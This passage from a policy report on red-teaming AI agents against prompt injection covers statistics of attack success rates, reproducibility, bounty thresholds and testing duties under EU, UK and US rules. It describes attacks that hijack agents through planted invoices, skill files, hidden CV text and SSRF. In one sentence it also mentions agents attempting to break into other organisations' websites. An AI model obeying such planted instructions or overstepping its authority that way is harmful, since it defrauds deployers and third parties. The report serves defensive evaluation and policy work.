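| *Decision Hijacking* | 3 | The attacker's action came up equally often in 506 of 510 cases |
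| *SkillSafetyBench* | 3 | 27 of 30 categories stayed within one success |
| *Divide and Inject* | 3 | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points |
| Na and colleagues | 3 | Average difference of 4.2 points; 90% of pairs within 11 |
| He and colleagues | 3 | Standard deviation of 7.1 points on average, and up to 11.5 |

Long interactions seem to vary more than single choices, as expected if small differences accumulate. Sample size also matters. Na and colleagues calculated each rate from 27 to 50 trading decisions, so changing one decision would move a rate by 2 to 3.7 percentage points. With so few decisions, a five-point gap between two agents is weak evidence that either is safer.

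Rankings were more reproducible than success rates. In *Divide and Inject*, the same attack method had the higher average success rate on all four models. The configurations that Na and colleagues tested kept nearly the same order from run to run, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

All these teams reran their own tests with their own software. Another team would probably get results further from the original, because it would also have to choose an attacking model and a judge. Such choices can greatly affect the results. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the measured success of the same attack from 86% to 32%.

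Reproducibility also depends on how a team selects its attacks. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only attack texts that had succeeded ten times in a row during the search, instead of once, the rate under the ten-verdict rule rose by 12 to 30 points. Two teams using the same published method could therefore get different results if one kept texts that had worked by luck. The experiments used text-only attacks on five models with downloadable weights, so the effects may be larger or smaller for commercial agents.

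### From one attempt to many

An attack success rate needs a rule for counting attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a rate of 3%, an attacker who can send 50 emails has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

That calculation assumes every case is equally vulnerable. If half the cases are immune and an attempt succeeds 6% of the time on the other half, the average for one attempt is still 3%. But 50 attempts succeed in only 48% of cases, because they break about 95% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest. Readers can't tell these situations apart if a tester reports only the average.

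*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in January 2025, describes tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated services. The attacker's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

Anthropic has since published rates for several attempts on newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan's benchmark, and VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. The last column below shows the formula's prediction based on the rate for one attempt.

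| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, probably because in some cases almost every attempt fails. But the rate for one attempt underestimates the success of repeated attempts by even more. A deployer who read that a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeds 4.7% of the time might not expect a persistent attacker to succeed 63% of the time.

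Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to extrapolate. They let the success rate differ from case to case, following a flexible curve called a beta distribution. For a large number of attempts N, the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds is then approximately

1 − C × N^(−α),

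where C and α are constants estimated from the test. The smaller α is, the more cases have a success rate close to zero and the more slowly the total rises. From 100 attempts per case, the method predicted the result of 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

Fitting this curve to the Opus 4.5 figures for 10 and 100 attempts gives an α of about 0.25 and a predicted success rate of roughly 79% after 1,000 attempts. The fit is rough because it uses only two points, and Feng and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, not tool calls. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

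Repeated attempts also have to differ from one another, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by counting the distinct responses.

The right number of attempts to report depends on how often the attacker can try, which could be once a month for a supplier submitting invoices or hundreds of times for a stranger sending emails. Most developers don't publish enough to cover both cases. When VentureBeat compared safety documents for models current in the spring of 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

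### Small samples and zero successes

If an attack succeeds in five attempts out of ten, the measured rate is 50%, but the true rate could easily be much higher or lower. Monteuuis and colleagues report their rates with Wilson intervals, which remain reliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For a measured rate p̂ in n attempts, the 95% interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

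If an attack succeeds in five of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 24% to 76%, compared with 40% to 60% for fifty successes in a hundred attempts. Ten attempts can be enough to show that an attack can work, but they are too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

If all n attempts fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, as a rule of thumb. After 300 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to the attacks, system and tasks tested. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, so 300 failures of one attack text on one task are much weaker evidence than 300 failures of varied texts on varied tasks.

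Saban's results show that a low bound on an attack success rate may apply only to the attacks and agents tested. Attacks written by hand failed in all 140 attempts on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which gives an upper confidence bound of 2.6% on the success rate. Saban then attacked coding agents running the same models by planting instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a type of task. The most effective attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts, and the most effective one on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100.

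Saban suggests that developers have trained their models mainly against attacks on browsers. That is plausible for skill files, but coding agents aren't always more vulnerable. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same model was vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. A deployer should look for results from a setting close to its own.

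Willison (2026) describes a public assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. By the rule of three, the success rate of similar attempts was below 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Willison still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Attacks refined until they work

Real attackers read the response to a failed attempt and change the next one. The twentieth attempt may then have a much better chance than the first, so no single success probability p describes every attempt, and the formula for k attempts no longer applies. Testers can instead report the share of cases in which a particular attacker succeeded within a stated limit of attempts or time.

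Stopping at the first success can make an attack look more reliable than it is. Suppose a tester writes 20 attack texts, each of which works 5% of the time, and tries each once. There is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If the tester reports that text as a working attack, another team will find that it fails 19 times out of 20 on average.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report in *REPRO* that their automated search reached a 100% success rate on all 36 models they tested, with a median of 24 queries per harmful request. They acknowledge that the search stopped as soon as the judge accepted a response, and that the same judge supplied the reported rate. The 100% therefore means the search always found something the judge accepted, but it doesn't measure how often the resulting texts would work again.

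Success rates are more reproducible when testers stop changing the attack, run it on fresh attempts and report only those results. In January 2025, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The model had resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, so a tester who used only those would have seriously underestimated the risk.

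A large number of successes may also contain few distinct attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns of this repetition and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A team should group near-identical texts and report the number of groups as well as the number of successes.

### New tasks, new models and updates

CAISI's team developed its new attacks in the simulated office, but the attacks carried over well to tasks in AgentDojo's travel, banking and workplace-chat environments. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the setting.

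Findings carry over less predictably to another model. He et al. found that adding prompt injection to a simulated scammer's ordinary persuasion had opposite effects on two models in Chinese-language tasks. The scammer's success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because the injected text made the scam easier to recognise.

A model update can sharply change an attack's success rate. Saban cites Anthropic's browser tests, in which the rate fell from 49.36% on Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6. A red team should therefore retest as thoroughly after an update as after a fix.

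Providers eventually withdraw their models, and then nobody outside the provider can repeat the test. Anthropic has withdrawn the whole Claude 3 family from its public interface, including the model CAISI tested. Saban planned to check earlier papers' results using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but couldn't.

Saban also audited six papers on attacks against agents that operate a computer, and concluded that four had both tested a retired model and left attack texts unreleased. That count is somewhat harsh, since some of the four had also tested models that were still available. The unreleased texts are the clearer problem, because none of the six papers had released all of them, though one had released the model that generated them.

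Saban tried to recreate several of the attacks from the papers' descriptions, and all 40 attempts on newer models failed. Saban thinks the original texts would probably have worked better, but the newer models might have resisted those too. A small automated search for better wording also failed in all 100 attempts, so the question remains open. Another team evidently cannot check an attack's published success rate from a description alone.

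### OpenAI's 50% rule

In OpenAI's safety bounty programme, a report that attacker text can hijack someone else's agent qualifies only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The programme's announcement doesn't specify how many trials to run, or whether the attack has to work on one task or several.

The number of trials strongly affects the result. The table shows how often an attack would meet the threshold of success in at least half of its trials.

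| True success rate | Passes with 10 trials | Passes with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten trials, more than a third of attacks with a true success rate of 40% would pass, and a sixth of those with a true rate of 60% would fail. A researcher could also run three sets of ten and submit the best one, which would raise the chance of passing to 75% for an attack with a true rate of 40%.

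The rule makes sense as a filter because reviewers have limited time and can quickly confirm an attack that works half the time. They can also tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack used to succeed half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row without a fix would be about 1 in 1,000. If it used to succeed 2% of the time, ten failures would be likely even if OpenAI had fixed nothing, and reviewers would need about 150 attempts to be reasonably sure. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues that come with recommended fixes.

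The rule is a poor measure of danger. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page can succeed even if it works far less than half the time. If 10,000 agents read the page and 5% obey the text, the attacker has hijacked about 500 of them. The threshold also doesn't account for harm. An attack that empties a bank account one time in fifty may be worse than one that reveals a meeting's title nine times in ten, but only the second would meet the threshold.

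The rule may also become less useful as models improve. If developers block the reliable attacks, most of the remaining ones will work only occasionally, and researchers would have no reason to report them to this programme. OpenAI sends ordinary security flaws to a separate programme, so the threshold shouldn't exclude a flaw in its servers that appears only rarely.

OpenAI could keep most of the benefit by stating the number of trials and lowering the threshold for more harmful actions. A deployer's own red team needs a threshold less because it doesn't have to sort through reports from strangers. It should report an attack that works 2% of the time, along with the number of attempts and how much harm each success would cause.

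### What a report has to record

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a short checklist of what papers on jailbreaks should report: how many consecutive successes an attack needed to be selected, how many consecutive verdicts it needed to count as successful, and the judge's temperature. A report on an agent also needs to describe the agent's tools, permissions and environment, because its behavior depends on them.

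| What to record | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact attack text, where the team planted it, and how many other texts it tried | To run the same attack and allow for lucky selection |
| The model's dated version, its settings, the safeguards in use and the date of the test | To notice an update |
| The agent's software version, instructions, tool schemas and permissions | To rebuild the agent |
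| Saved copies of the documents, web pages and memory at the start | To begin from the same state |
| Attempts and successes for each case, and the rule for stopping | To calculate intervals and rates for repeated attempts |
| The test of success, with the judge's version and settings | To count successes in the same way |
| Results of runs without an attack | To separate the attack's effect from ordinary failures |

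The team should keep the full logs. If the provider retires the model, nobody can rerun the attack, but another team can still check from the logs whether the original testers counted correctly.

The exact attack text is the hardest item to share. Saban wants researchers to publish either the texts or the model that generated them, because otherwise nobody can check the reported results. But attackers can use published texts too, and fixing one product may not protect others, since some attacks in the 2026 competition worked on several models.

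Bounty rules can prevent researchers from publishing their findings. An earlier version of OpenAI's security rules required researchers to keep details confidential until the company authorised their release. SecurityWeek reports that the safety programme follows the security programme's rules, with several additions. If the confidentiality rule still applies, researchers have to prove to OpenAI that an attack is repeatable, but need its permission before they can let anyone else check it.

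A red team can give the complete record to the deployer and the provider and publish everything except the attack text. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about a long text but lets readers check later that a released text is the one the team tested. Withholding the text until the provider retires the model protects that model's users, but by then outsiders can no longer rerun the attack. It would be better to give the text in confidence to an independent laboratory, which could repeat the test while the model is still in service.

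## Testing duties in existing law and standards

Nearly all the testing described so far was voluntary. As of December 2026, EU law requires the developers of the most powerful models to attack those models, and some large financial companies to let testers attack their live systems. Neither the EU nor the US federal government requires companies in general to red-team the agents they deploy, although some older cybersecurity rules apply to a few of those agents.

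### What the EU AI Act asks of providers

The most explicit red-teaming duty in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, falls on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. Article 55, reproduced in *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires these providers to evaluate their models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", and to report serious incidents. They can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a European standard exists.

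The duty concerns the model, so a provider could meet it by attacking the model in simulated services. A customer would learn little about their own agent from those tests, because the provider doesn't know which credentials the customer gave a payment tool, whether a page reader can reach the metadata service, or who can write to the document store.

Article 15 is more relevant to agents because it covers whole systems. It applies to high-risk systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must design these systems to resist outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Hiding text in a CV to raise the candidate's score seems to be such an attempt.

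Article 15's list of AI-specific attacks includes poisoned training data, confidentiality attacks and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article doesn't mention prompt injection or tools, but a planted instruction could count as one of those inputs. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against the Act's requirements, including cybersecurity. Together, the two articles require some security testing but let the provider choose the attacks, the testers and the pass mark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds shortcomings in the cybersecurity provisions of Articles 15 and 55.

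A company that builds its own agent may have these duties too. The Act's definition of a provider, quoted in an annotated copy of *Article 26*, includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. An employer that builds a CV-scoring agent on a bought model could therefore be both its provider and its deployer. Article 15 would then cover the agent's tools and retrieval store as parts of the system. An agent that only pays suppliers' bills would probably not be high-risk, even if it could lose a lot of money.

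None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Systems already in use on those dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030. Developers often give agents new tools, and it is unclear whether connecting one counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, an employer could deploy a harmless agent in 2027 and connect it to the payroll in 2028 without having to test it under Article 15.

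The Omnibus mentions agents once, when it lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies that outside assessors can apply to examine, and it sets no test for agents. It also lets authorities fine companies that breach Article 25(4), a change that may matter more for tools. That article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A red team could use such an agreement to get a supplier's help in testing a tool. However, suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, and many of the flawed MCP servers in published studies were open source.

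One new rule already gives reproducibility some legal weight. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, the ban depends on whether such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whether the provider has adequate safeguards. The recital explaining the ban gives no rate or number of attempts, so regulators may face the same problem as OpenAI's bounty reviewers.

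### What the Act asks of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the systems, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think normal use may create a serious risk, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

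Article 26 does not require a deployer to attack the system or test it before use. A duty could still arise indirectly if the provider's instructions include testing the tools and data that deployers connect. The logs would help a red team, but monitoring detects only attacks that someone has already tried.

The duty to suspend may discourage testing. A deployer whose red team finds a serious weakness may have to report it and switch the system off, while a competitor that did not test its system can keep running it. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by giving companies a reasonable time to fix weaknesses they find through testing.

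### Compulsory red teaming in finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied to financial companies since January 2025, is the closest working model of compulsory red teaming for organisations that use technology. DORA calls the exercise threat-led penetration testing. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, quotes the definition, under which testers attack a company's critical live systems by imitating the methods of real attackers who pose a genuine threat to it.

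Supervisors select the companies that must run a test. Under the European Union's detailed rules, the default list includes systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, and the largest trading venues and insurers. It also includes payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. A supervisor can exempt a company whose risks don't justify a test, or add one that the list omits. The European Central Bank is the supervisor in charge for the euro area's most significant banks, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

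The article reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) requires threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years, though a supervisor can lengthen or shorten that interval. Each test must cover several or all of the company's critical or important functions.

A test begins when the supervisor notifies the company. The company then has six months to propose a scope, which its board and the supervisor must approve. An outside threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the company and how, and the manager of the test picks at least three scenarios. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the testers and the defenders write separate reports, replay the attack together and discuss alternatives.

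The defenders don't know about the test until it ends. The European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) explains that staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. If the testers get stuck, the company can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the later steps. Similarly, if a red team testing an agent plants a document that never reaches the top search results, the company could place it in the agent's context to see what happens next.

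The rules require an outside team to have a manager with five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, at least two other testers with two years each, five references and professional insurance. Companies can use their own staff with the supervisor's approval, but they must hire outsiders for every third test, and significant banks must always use outsiders. The required skills include exploit development, social engineering and physical break-ins, but not AI. Many people who are good at attacking agents would lack the required experience. A company can make exceptions if it records how it has dealt with the added risk.

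Testing live systems can crash them or expose customers' data, so the company has to assess those risks beforehand and can suspend the test. Testers must not knowingly interrupt a critical function or touch systems outside the agreed scope. These limits may be harder to keep when testing an agent, since it could contact an outside system without being told to.

The supervisor approves the scope, the threat report and the attack plan, gets updates at least weekly, and receives both teams' reports. At the end, the company sends the supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan that gives the root cause of each weakness, the fix, the people responsible and the risk of leaving it unfixed. The supervisor then issues an attestation, which confirms that the company carried out the test properly but does not certify that the company is secure.

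### Would these tests reach a bank's agent?

DORA's red-teaming rules neither mention nor exclude AI agents. An agent that helps run a critical function, such as payments, can be in scope. Whether testers attack it depends on the scenarios. Most scenarios must reflect known threats, and a threat intelligence provider may find few public cases of criminals hijacking a bank's agent. The rules allow one scenario to be forward-looking and partly fictional, and a planted invoice would fit well there.

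Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a single test would take more than a year if every stage took the full time allowed and the attack lasted the minimum 12 weeks. Anthropic released both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026, so a bank could replace its agent's model several times before the final report and many times before the next test. Findings about network access and permissions would probably still apply after those updates, but attack success rates would not.

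DORA also has an ordinary testing programme that covers far more companies. Every year, all but the smallest financial companies must run appropriate tests on all systems that support critical or important functions. A bank probably already has to test a payment agent under this rule. But the company chooses the kind of test, and the options range from penetration tests to questionnaires and automated scans. Questionnaires and scans would be unlikely to reveal how the agent responds to hostile text.

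### CBEST and the payment-card rule

DORA's regime follows TIBER-EU, a European framework for threat-led tests, which drew on CBEST. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and UK regulators use it to test selected banks and other important financial firms. Like DORA's tests, CBEST combines threat intelligence with covert attacks on live systems. The main legal difference is that CBEST is a supervisory tool, and no statute sets how often firms must be tested.

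Card companies and banks require businesses that handle card data, by contract, to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Requirement 11.4 of the standard calls for internal and external penetration tests every year and after any significant change. The business must fix the exploitable weaknesses and test again. Small shops that leave card handling to a payment company often have lighter duties.

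| | DORA's threat-led tests | CBEST | Payment-card rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Financial companies chosen by supervisors | UK financial firms chosen by regulators | Businesses that store, process or transmit card data |
| How often | Normally at least every three years | When regulators ask | Every year and after a significant change |
| Who may test | Outside testers, or approved staff for up to two tests in three | Accredited outside firms | Qualified staff or outsiders who are independent of the systems |
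| Who sees the results | The supervisor | The regulators | The business and whoever assesses its compliance |

The card rule is much less demanding than the other two, but it suits agents better in one respect. Testing after each significant change could catch a new tool within weeks, while a three-year cycle might miss it. The rule also requires businesses to check that the network barriers around card data work. If an agent's page reader can get through those barriers by SSRF, a thorough tester ought to find out, even if the agent isn't meant to handle card data. CBEST and DORA tests would cover an agent only if the chosen scenarios involved it.

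### Agent security work at NIST

NIST does its work on agent security through CAISI, which worked on the 2026 competition and AgentDojo and also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that attackers could get DeepSeek's models to send phishing emails, run malware and hand over login credentials more easily than they could leading US models.

CAISI has also asked companies how they secure agents, with replies due by 9 March 2026. MeriTalk reports that the questions covered patching, limited permissions and ways to undo an agent's actions. CAISI also asked about harm from uncompromised models, which would include overstepping. It excluded retrieval systems that don't act autonomously, so a question-answering system that leaks one customer's documents to another would fall outside the inquiry.

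Companies are free to ignore the evidence and guidance that this work produces. The executive order that President Trump signed shortly before 4 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A review before release would not examine the tools that a customer connects to the model later.

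### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. The best documented, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a 269-page discussion draft described in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The act would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits.

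Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a bill on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer. One sponsor said it focuses only on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. A company that only connects one of those models to its mailbox and bank account would have no duty under the bill.

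*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability might have applied to OpenAI when its agents tried to break into other organisations' websites. All three proposals would set up evaluations, but as Transformer describes them, the duties fall on developers, and none would require a deployer to test its own agent.

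Congress may not act soon. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Some states have moved faster. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws govern frontier AI, so they do little to make an ordinary company test its own agent.

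### Guidance that does address deployers

Voluntary guidance goes further than the law. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) distinguishes developers from "system operators", the organisations that embed an AI system in their own infrastructure. It calls for operators to test a system before deploying it, with the developer's help, and recommends independent testers with skills suited to the system. ETSI, a European standards body, has turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223. This guidance is the clearest official statement that deployers should do their own security testing, but it covers AI in general and doesn't specify how to test an agent's tools.

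Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to test whole workflows before deployment, including whether the agent calls its tools correctly and follows policy. The framework is voluntary, as is the Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide.

A voluntary text can have some legal effect. A large customer may write it into a contract, as the card companies did with their standard, or a court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Neither is certain, and ignoring the UK code or the Singapore framework currently breaks no law.

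### The same agent at different companies

The table shows whether each instrument would make a company test its own agent.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Tools | Network reach | Retrieval store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force for model providers | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, if the company is the provider of a high-risk agent | Probably, on the same condition | Probably, on the same condition |
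| AI Act, Article 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless the provider's instructions ask for it | Same | Same |
| DORA, threat-led tests | In force | If a scenario includes them | If a scenario includes it | If a scenario includes it |
| DORA, yearly tests | In force | If they support a critical function | If it affects a critical function | If it supports a critical function |
| CBEST | In use | If a scenario includes them | If a scenario includes it | If a scenario includes it |
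| Payment-card rule | In force by contract | If they handle card data | Yes, around card systems | If it holds card data |
| CAISI's work | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| The three US proposals | Not law | No | No | No |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Recommended in general terms | Recommended in general terms | Recommended in general terms |
| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | Recommended | As part of the workflow | As part of the workflow |

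Suppose a furniture maker, an online shop and a large bank all use the same bill-paying agent. None of these instruments requires the furniture maker, which takes no card payments, to test the agent. The shop has to test it if it can reach card data. The bank probably has to test it every year, and may also have to undergo a 12-week simulated attack. A thief could steal from all three by planting an invoice, and the furniture maker might be the least able to survive the loss.

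Even the bank's tests could miss some of the attacks on retrieval pipelines. Penetration testers look mainly for ways past security controls, but a customer can extract the contents of a data store with ordinary questions, and a supplier can put a thief's account number in its own directory entry, without bypassing any. Testers would look for these attacks only if the goals of the test included them.

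## What a mandatory regime for deployers would need to specify

No law requires the furniture maker to test its bill-paying agent, and none of the three main proposals in Congress would change that. Whether a law should do so depends on who controls the risk and whether compulsory tests would be any good.

A hypothetical mid-sized insurer illustrates what such a law would have to settle. Its agent handles home and motor claims, using a web reader to check repair prices, a document store of policies and past claims, and a tool that can pay up to $5,000 without approval. Strangers write much of what the agent reads, including claim letters, repair invoices and web pages. The insurer rents the model from a provider and pays claims through a bank.

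### The argument for a duty

The argument for a mandatory regime is that the risk depends on tools, credentials, network position and documents that only the deployer controls, that the provider's tests cannot cover these, and that voluntary testing is not enough.

The first premise has wide support in the replies to CAISI's 2026 request for information. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), from a Washington think tank, says that security risk "is not an inherent property of the model" and lists ten features of a deployment that change it, including who can write to the agent's inputs, what the agent may do and how well the deployer has isolated it. TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, reports that many of the most consequential weaknesses arise where a system's parts connect. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which AI developers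 support, warns that unsafe configuration opens routes to data that a model's safety filters were not designed to manage.

AI developers benefit from this view because it moves responsibility to their customers, but independent cases support it. For example, most of the weaknesses in Unit 42's investment assistant came from its tools and configuration.

Other companies also affect how secure a deployed agent is. Suppliers write the tools, cloud companies choose the default settings, and in the 2026 competition attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. But only the insurer decides to combine these parts and let the resulting system pay out $5,000. That decision is a reasonable basis for a duty, although other companies will have to fix some of the problems the tests find.

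The second premise depends on what the provider sells. Hayum and colleagues say that a provider that sells only a model can vouch for which model answered, but not for the instructions, tools and software a customer added. A company that also runs the agent platform can vouch for more. It could test its standard web reader once for all its customers, and a law should let them reuse the result. But the company still wouldn't know about errors in a customer's own data, such as the insurer having filed one claimant's medical report under another's name.

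There is less evidence for the third premise. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, write that security measures for deployed agents are "not yet universally implemented", but give no figures. Several pressures could also lead companies to test without a statute. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, expect courts to treat any published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurance underwriters to adopt it. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, considers clear legal liability the most effective way to get companies to adopt security practices.

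Liability works best when victims can trace their loss to the agent and the company can afford to pay them. A claimant whose medical report leaked may never learn how it happened. The furniture maker loses its own money if its agent pays a thief, so it already has a good reason to test. Voluntary testing is therefore most likely to fall short when outsiders bear the harm. This supports requiring tests for agents that can harm outsiders much more strongly than it supports requiring them for every agent.

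Most of the organisations that answered CAISI would oppose any mandate. Cybersecurity Dive reports more than 930 comments, and Wallsten and Oh Lam count just over 80 of them as substantive. The most common request was to extend existing frameworks, and the trade associations wanted the result to be voluntary. *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that two banking associations asked for the same. These filings are good evidence of what organised industry wants, but they don't establish that voluntary testing is adequate.

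### Whether compulsory tests would help

The argument also needs a fourth premise, that a legal duty would produce tests that find weaknesses and get them fixed. Critics of AI red teaming have given reasons to doubt this. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six industry exercises and the research literature. They think red teaming is useful, but that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes a similar criticism and notes the lack of standards for reports and for checking repairs. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for more public red teaming, concedes that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

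These critics wrote mainly about models that produce text, where people often disagree about what counts as harmful. It is easier to establish whether an agent sent money to the wrong account. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to a vague duty than to a precise one.

A duty to test could also make testing worse. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about weaknesses. If the insurer expects a fine for each weakness found, it will look for testers who find few. A law can reduce this problem by penalising companies for failing to test or repair, rather than for what a test uncovers.

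Lawmakers could instead require a result and leave the method open. CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) recommends this approach, which it compares to performance-based rules in aviation. For the insurer, the law might require that nothing a claimant writes can cause a payment to an account the insurer has not verified. Such a rule would still make sense after the model changes. But someone has to run a red-team test to check that the insurer achieves this result when a claimant is trying to prevent it. The better design seems to be a law that states the results and requires tests as evidence of them.

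### Which agents to cover

Covering every agent would be simple but wasteful. Exempting small companies would address a real problem, because compliance costs fall harder on them. Wallsten and Oh Lam make this point, though they found only one filer, the app developers' association ACT, that raised the problem directly. But a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its agent can do, because a small clinic may hold thousands of patients' records.

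Mallah would set the level of testing by an agent's autonomy, authority, possible impact and environment. A read-only research assistant inside a company would need far less testing than a group of agents that can make payments. TechNet also wants testing to scale with autonomy and privilege. A company should be able to work out its category without hiring a consultant, so a law might reduce these factors to two questions: whether outsiders can influence what the agent reads, and what harm it could do to people outside the company.

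| Agent | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can't influence it, or it can't harm them | None |
| Outsiders can influence it, and it could do them harm that the company can reverse | Yearly test by the company's own trained staff |
| Outsiders can influence it, and it could do them serious harm that nobody can reverse | Independent test before launch and every year |

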